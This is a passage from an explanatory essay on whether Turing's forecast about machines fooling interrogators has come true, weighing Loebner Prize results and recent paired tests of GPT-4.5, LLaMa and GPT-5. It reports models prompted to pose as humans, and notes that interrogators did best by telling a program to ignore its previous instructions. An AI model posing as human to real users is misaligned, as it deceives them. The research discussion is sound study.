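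A fooling rate can't be calculated from a contest that doesn't use the paired format. ZDNet's report on the contest at Guildford restated the forecast as fooling people one time in three, but judges there gave each party a mark out of five. The winning program, Jabberwock, scored 1.928. The better of the two humans scored only 3.867, which meant "undecided" on the contest's scale.

Diane Proudfoot, the philosopher who studied Turing's radio scripts, objects to using his forecast as a scoring rule. She and her co-authors argue in *A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues, 2025) that a machine's score should be compared with how often interrogators guess wrong when a man imitates a woman.

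Her group later measured this. In 37 games between a man and a woman, interrogators identified the players correctly only 16 times, so the men fooled them 57 per cent of the time. (One sentence in the paper's results swaps the figures for its two games, but the abstract and the statistical analysis agree on which figure belongs to which game.) The sample is small, but the paper's margin of error puts the men's rate above 40 per cent. A program that fooled 30 per cent of interrogators would therefore fall well short of passing.

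### The contests of 2008 and 2014

The 2008 Loebner Prize took place at the University of Reading, in England. Five programs competed, and according to Strickland each fooled at least one judge. Elbot, the program that Smithsonian Magazine mentioned without naming, fooled three of the twelve judges. The judges in the paired final were therefore right about it 75 per cent of the time, and one more mistake would have brought them under Turing's limit.

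Twelve judges are too few to show whether Elbot's true fooling rate was above or below the limit. A program with a true rate of 30 per cent would fool three or fewer of twelve judges in about half of its contests.

In 2014 an event at the Royal Society in London marked sixty years since Turing's death. A program called Eugene Goostman, which posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, fooled ten of thirty judges, or 33 per cent, and the organisers announced that it had passed the Turing test. Temtsin and colleagues say the organisers misread Turing's forecast as a scoring rule. They also suspect that the judges made allowances for a boy's limited conversation.

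The Paris Review published a response by a writer who had been a Loebner confederate. He pointed out that the ten judges had each picked Goostman over a real person, which went further than finding it plausible. But he thought programs had made little progress in these contests since the early 1990s.

Ten out of thirty meets Turing's threshold, and his rules don't stop a machine from posing as a child. But the sample is again too small, since a program that fools 25 per cent of judges on average would fool ten or more out of thirty about one time in five. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also applies its objection about small trials to Goostman and to Cleverbot, a program that did even better in a 2011 demonstration. The 2014 result makes it plausible, but does not establish, that the forecast had come true by then.

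### Experiments with large language models

The Loebner Prize held its last contest in 2019, and larger experiments soon replaced it. In an online game called "Human or Not?", about 1.5 million people chatted for two minutes with a hidden partner, then guessed whether it was a person or a language model. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023) reports that players correctly identified about 73 per cent of the humans and 60 per cent of the programs.

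The formula for converting separate verdicts into a paired game gives (1 + 0.73 − 0.40)/2, or about 67 per cent, just within Turing's limit. But two minutes is less than he specified, and some players imitated chatbots for fun, which made the humans harder to recognise.

In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones, Rathi and colleagues, 2025), interrogators had five minutes and, again, one hidden partner at a time. They took OpenAI's GPT-4 for a human in 54 per cent of conversations, and took real people for human more often. By the same formula, they would have identified the human correctly more than 70 per cent of the time in a paired game only if they had accepted more than 94 per cent of the real people as human.

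A paired experiment makes such conversions unnecessary. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) reported the first results of one, and *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) added a longer version. The interrogator had two chat windows side by side, one with a human and one with a program, and up to five minutes to question both before deciding which was the human. The players were 126 psychology students at the University of California San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays volunteers to take part in research. Each took four turns as interrogator and four as the hidden human. The analysis covers 1,023 games.

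All the language models received a short prompt telling them to convince the interrogator that they were human, along with background information such as recent news. In some games the prompt also told the model to behave like an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. The researchers included ELIZA, the 1960s program on which Wallace modeled ALICE, to check that interrogators could recognize a weak chatbot as a machine.

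| Program | Fooling rate, students | Fooling rate, Prolific | Fooling rate, both | Interrogators' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% | 27% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% | 44% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% | 62% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% | 64% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% | 77% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% | 79% |

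With the persona, GPT-4.5 and LLaMa easily fulfilled the 70 per cent forecast. Interrogators chose GPT-4.5 over the real person nearly three-quarters of the time, which was possible because they compared both with their own idea of how a human types. Without the persona, the results for both models were close to the 70 per cent threshold. Interrogators overall were right less than 70 per cent of the time, but the students alone were right slightly more often than that.

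Interrogators most often made small talk, in 61 per cent of games, and asked questions about knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent. They did best when they typed something bizarre, such as nonsense words, or ordered the program to ignore its previous instructions.

Bergen says in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the models won by making mistakes as a person would, and he doubts that Turing had this kind of intelligence in mind. But Turing foresaw the tactic, as the wrong sum in his own example shows.

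LLaMa-3.1-405B has 405 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. At 16 bits each, they take up about 6.5 × 10¹² bits, some 6,500 times the storage in Turing's forecast.

### ELIZA's score and the Dartmouth judges

ELIZA, a program from the 1960s, would have fitted easily into Turing's 10⁹ bits. It fooled interrogators recruited through Prolific in 27 per cent of games. They played only 73 games against it, so its true fooling rate among such people could well be 30 per cent. This result casts doubt on whether Dartmouth settled the question of Turing's forecast. If a program that old can come so close, perhaps ALICE would have reached the threshold in 2000 with a less demanding panel.

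The interrogators' explanations make this less likely. Many judged ELIZA to be human because it didn't behave like the AI systems they knew. One found it sarcastic, and another wrote, "I don't think AI would be so rude." Judges in 2000 had no polite, fluent chatbots for comparison, so a clumsy or rude reply would have counted against a program. But some of the modern interrogators may have been careless, and average interrogators in 2000 could have been too. ELIZA's score makes it worth knowing who Moor's judges were.

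### A stricter test with the opposite result

Temtsin and colleagues also ran 37 games between a human and GPT-4-Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, and the interrogators were right in 36 of them. The games took place in person at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand, with the interrogator in a separate room. The researchers excluded people from computer science and philosophy, following Turing's 1952 remark about experts. Interrogators practised beforehand and could then continue until they had made up their minds, which took a median of 12 minutes.

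Temtsin and colleagues suggest that short time limits explain the earlier successes. Jones and Bergen tested this by repeating their experiment with 15-minute games and 205 new participants from Prolific. They used GPT-5 because OpenAI had retired GPT-4.5, and it fooled interrogators in 59 per cent of games. LLaMa's fooling rate was 56 per cent, down from 65 among Prolific participants in the shorter games, and ELIZA's fell from 27 to 17. Extra time probably helps interrogators, but by about ten percentage points, which is far too little to explain 36 correct answers out of 37. Temtsin and colleagues also found no significant effect of duration in their own data, although with only one wrong answer about the program, they could hardly have detected one.

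The choice of model and prompt probably mattered more. Jones and Bergen tried seven models and five prompts in advance and kept the best. Without a persona, GPT-4o, which is newer than GPT-4-Turbo, fooled only 21 per cent of their interrogators. Temtsin and colleagues gave GPT-4-Turbo the persona of a student at the university, but they told it to write formally, keep its answers to two sentences and make frequent grammatical errors. They chose GPT-4-Turbo over GPT-4 because it was cheaper. Their result is good evidence about that program with that prompt, but their suggestion that it may hold for other language models is hard to reconcile with GPT-5's 59 per cent.

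The interrogators may account for some of the rest. Someone who practises, plays a single game in a quiet room and has no deadline is likely to take more care than someone playing eight rounds online. Those in the quiet room also came from the same university as the hidden humans, and Jones and Bergen suggest that this advantage helped their own students do better than the Prolific participants. Neither experiment can separate these effects from the effect of the model.

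*Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap* (Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues, 2026) reports 72,191 tests with 1,916 human judges. Conversation was only one of the six tasks, so the study doesn't replicate either experiment.

Temtsin and colleagues are right that Turing set no time limit for the test itself. Theirs is also the only one of these experiments to measure how well a man imitates a woman, which Turing's comparative standard requires. But his forecast specifies five minutes of questioning and concerns the best program anyone can write. Jones and Bergen's experiment matches the forecast more closely on both points, and it puts the first clear success about 25 years after Turing's date.
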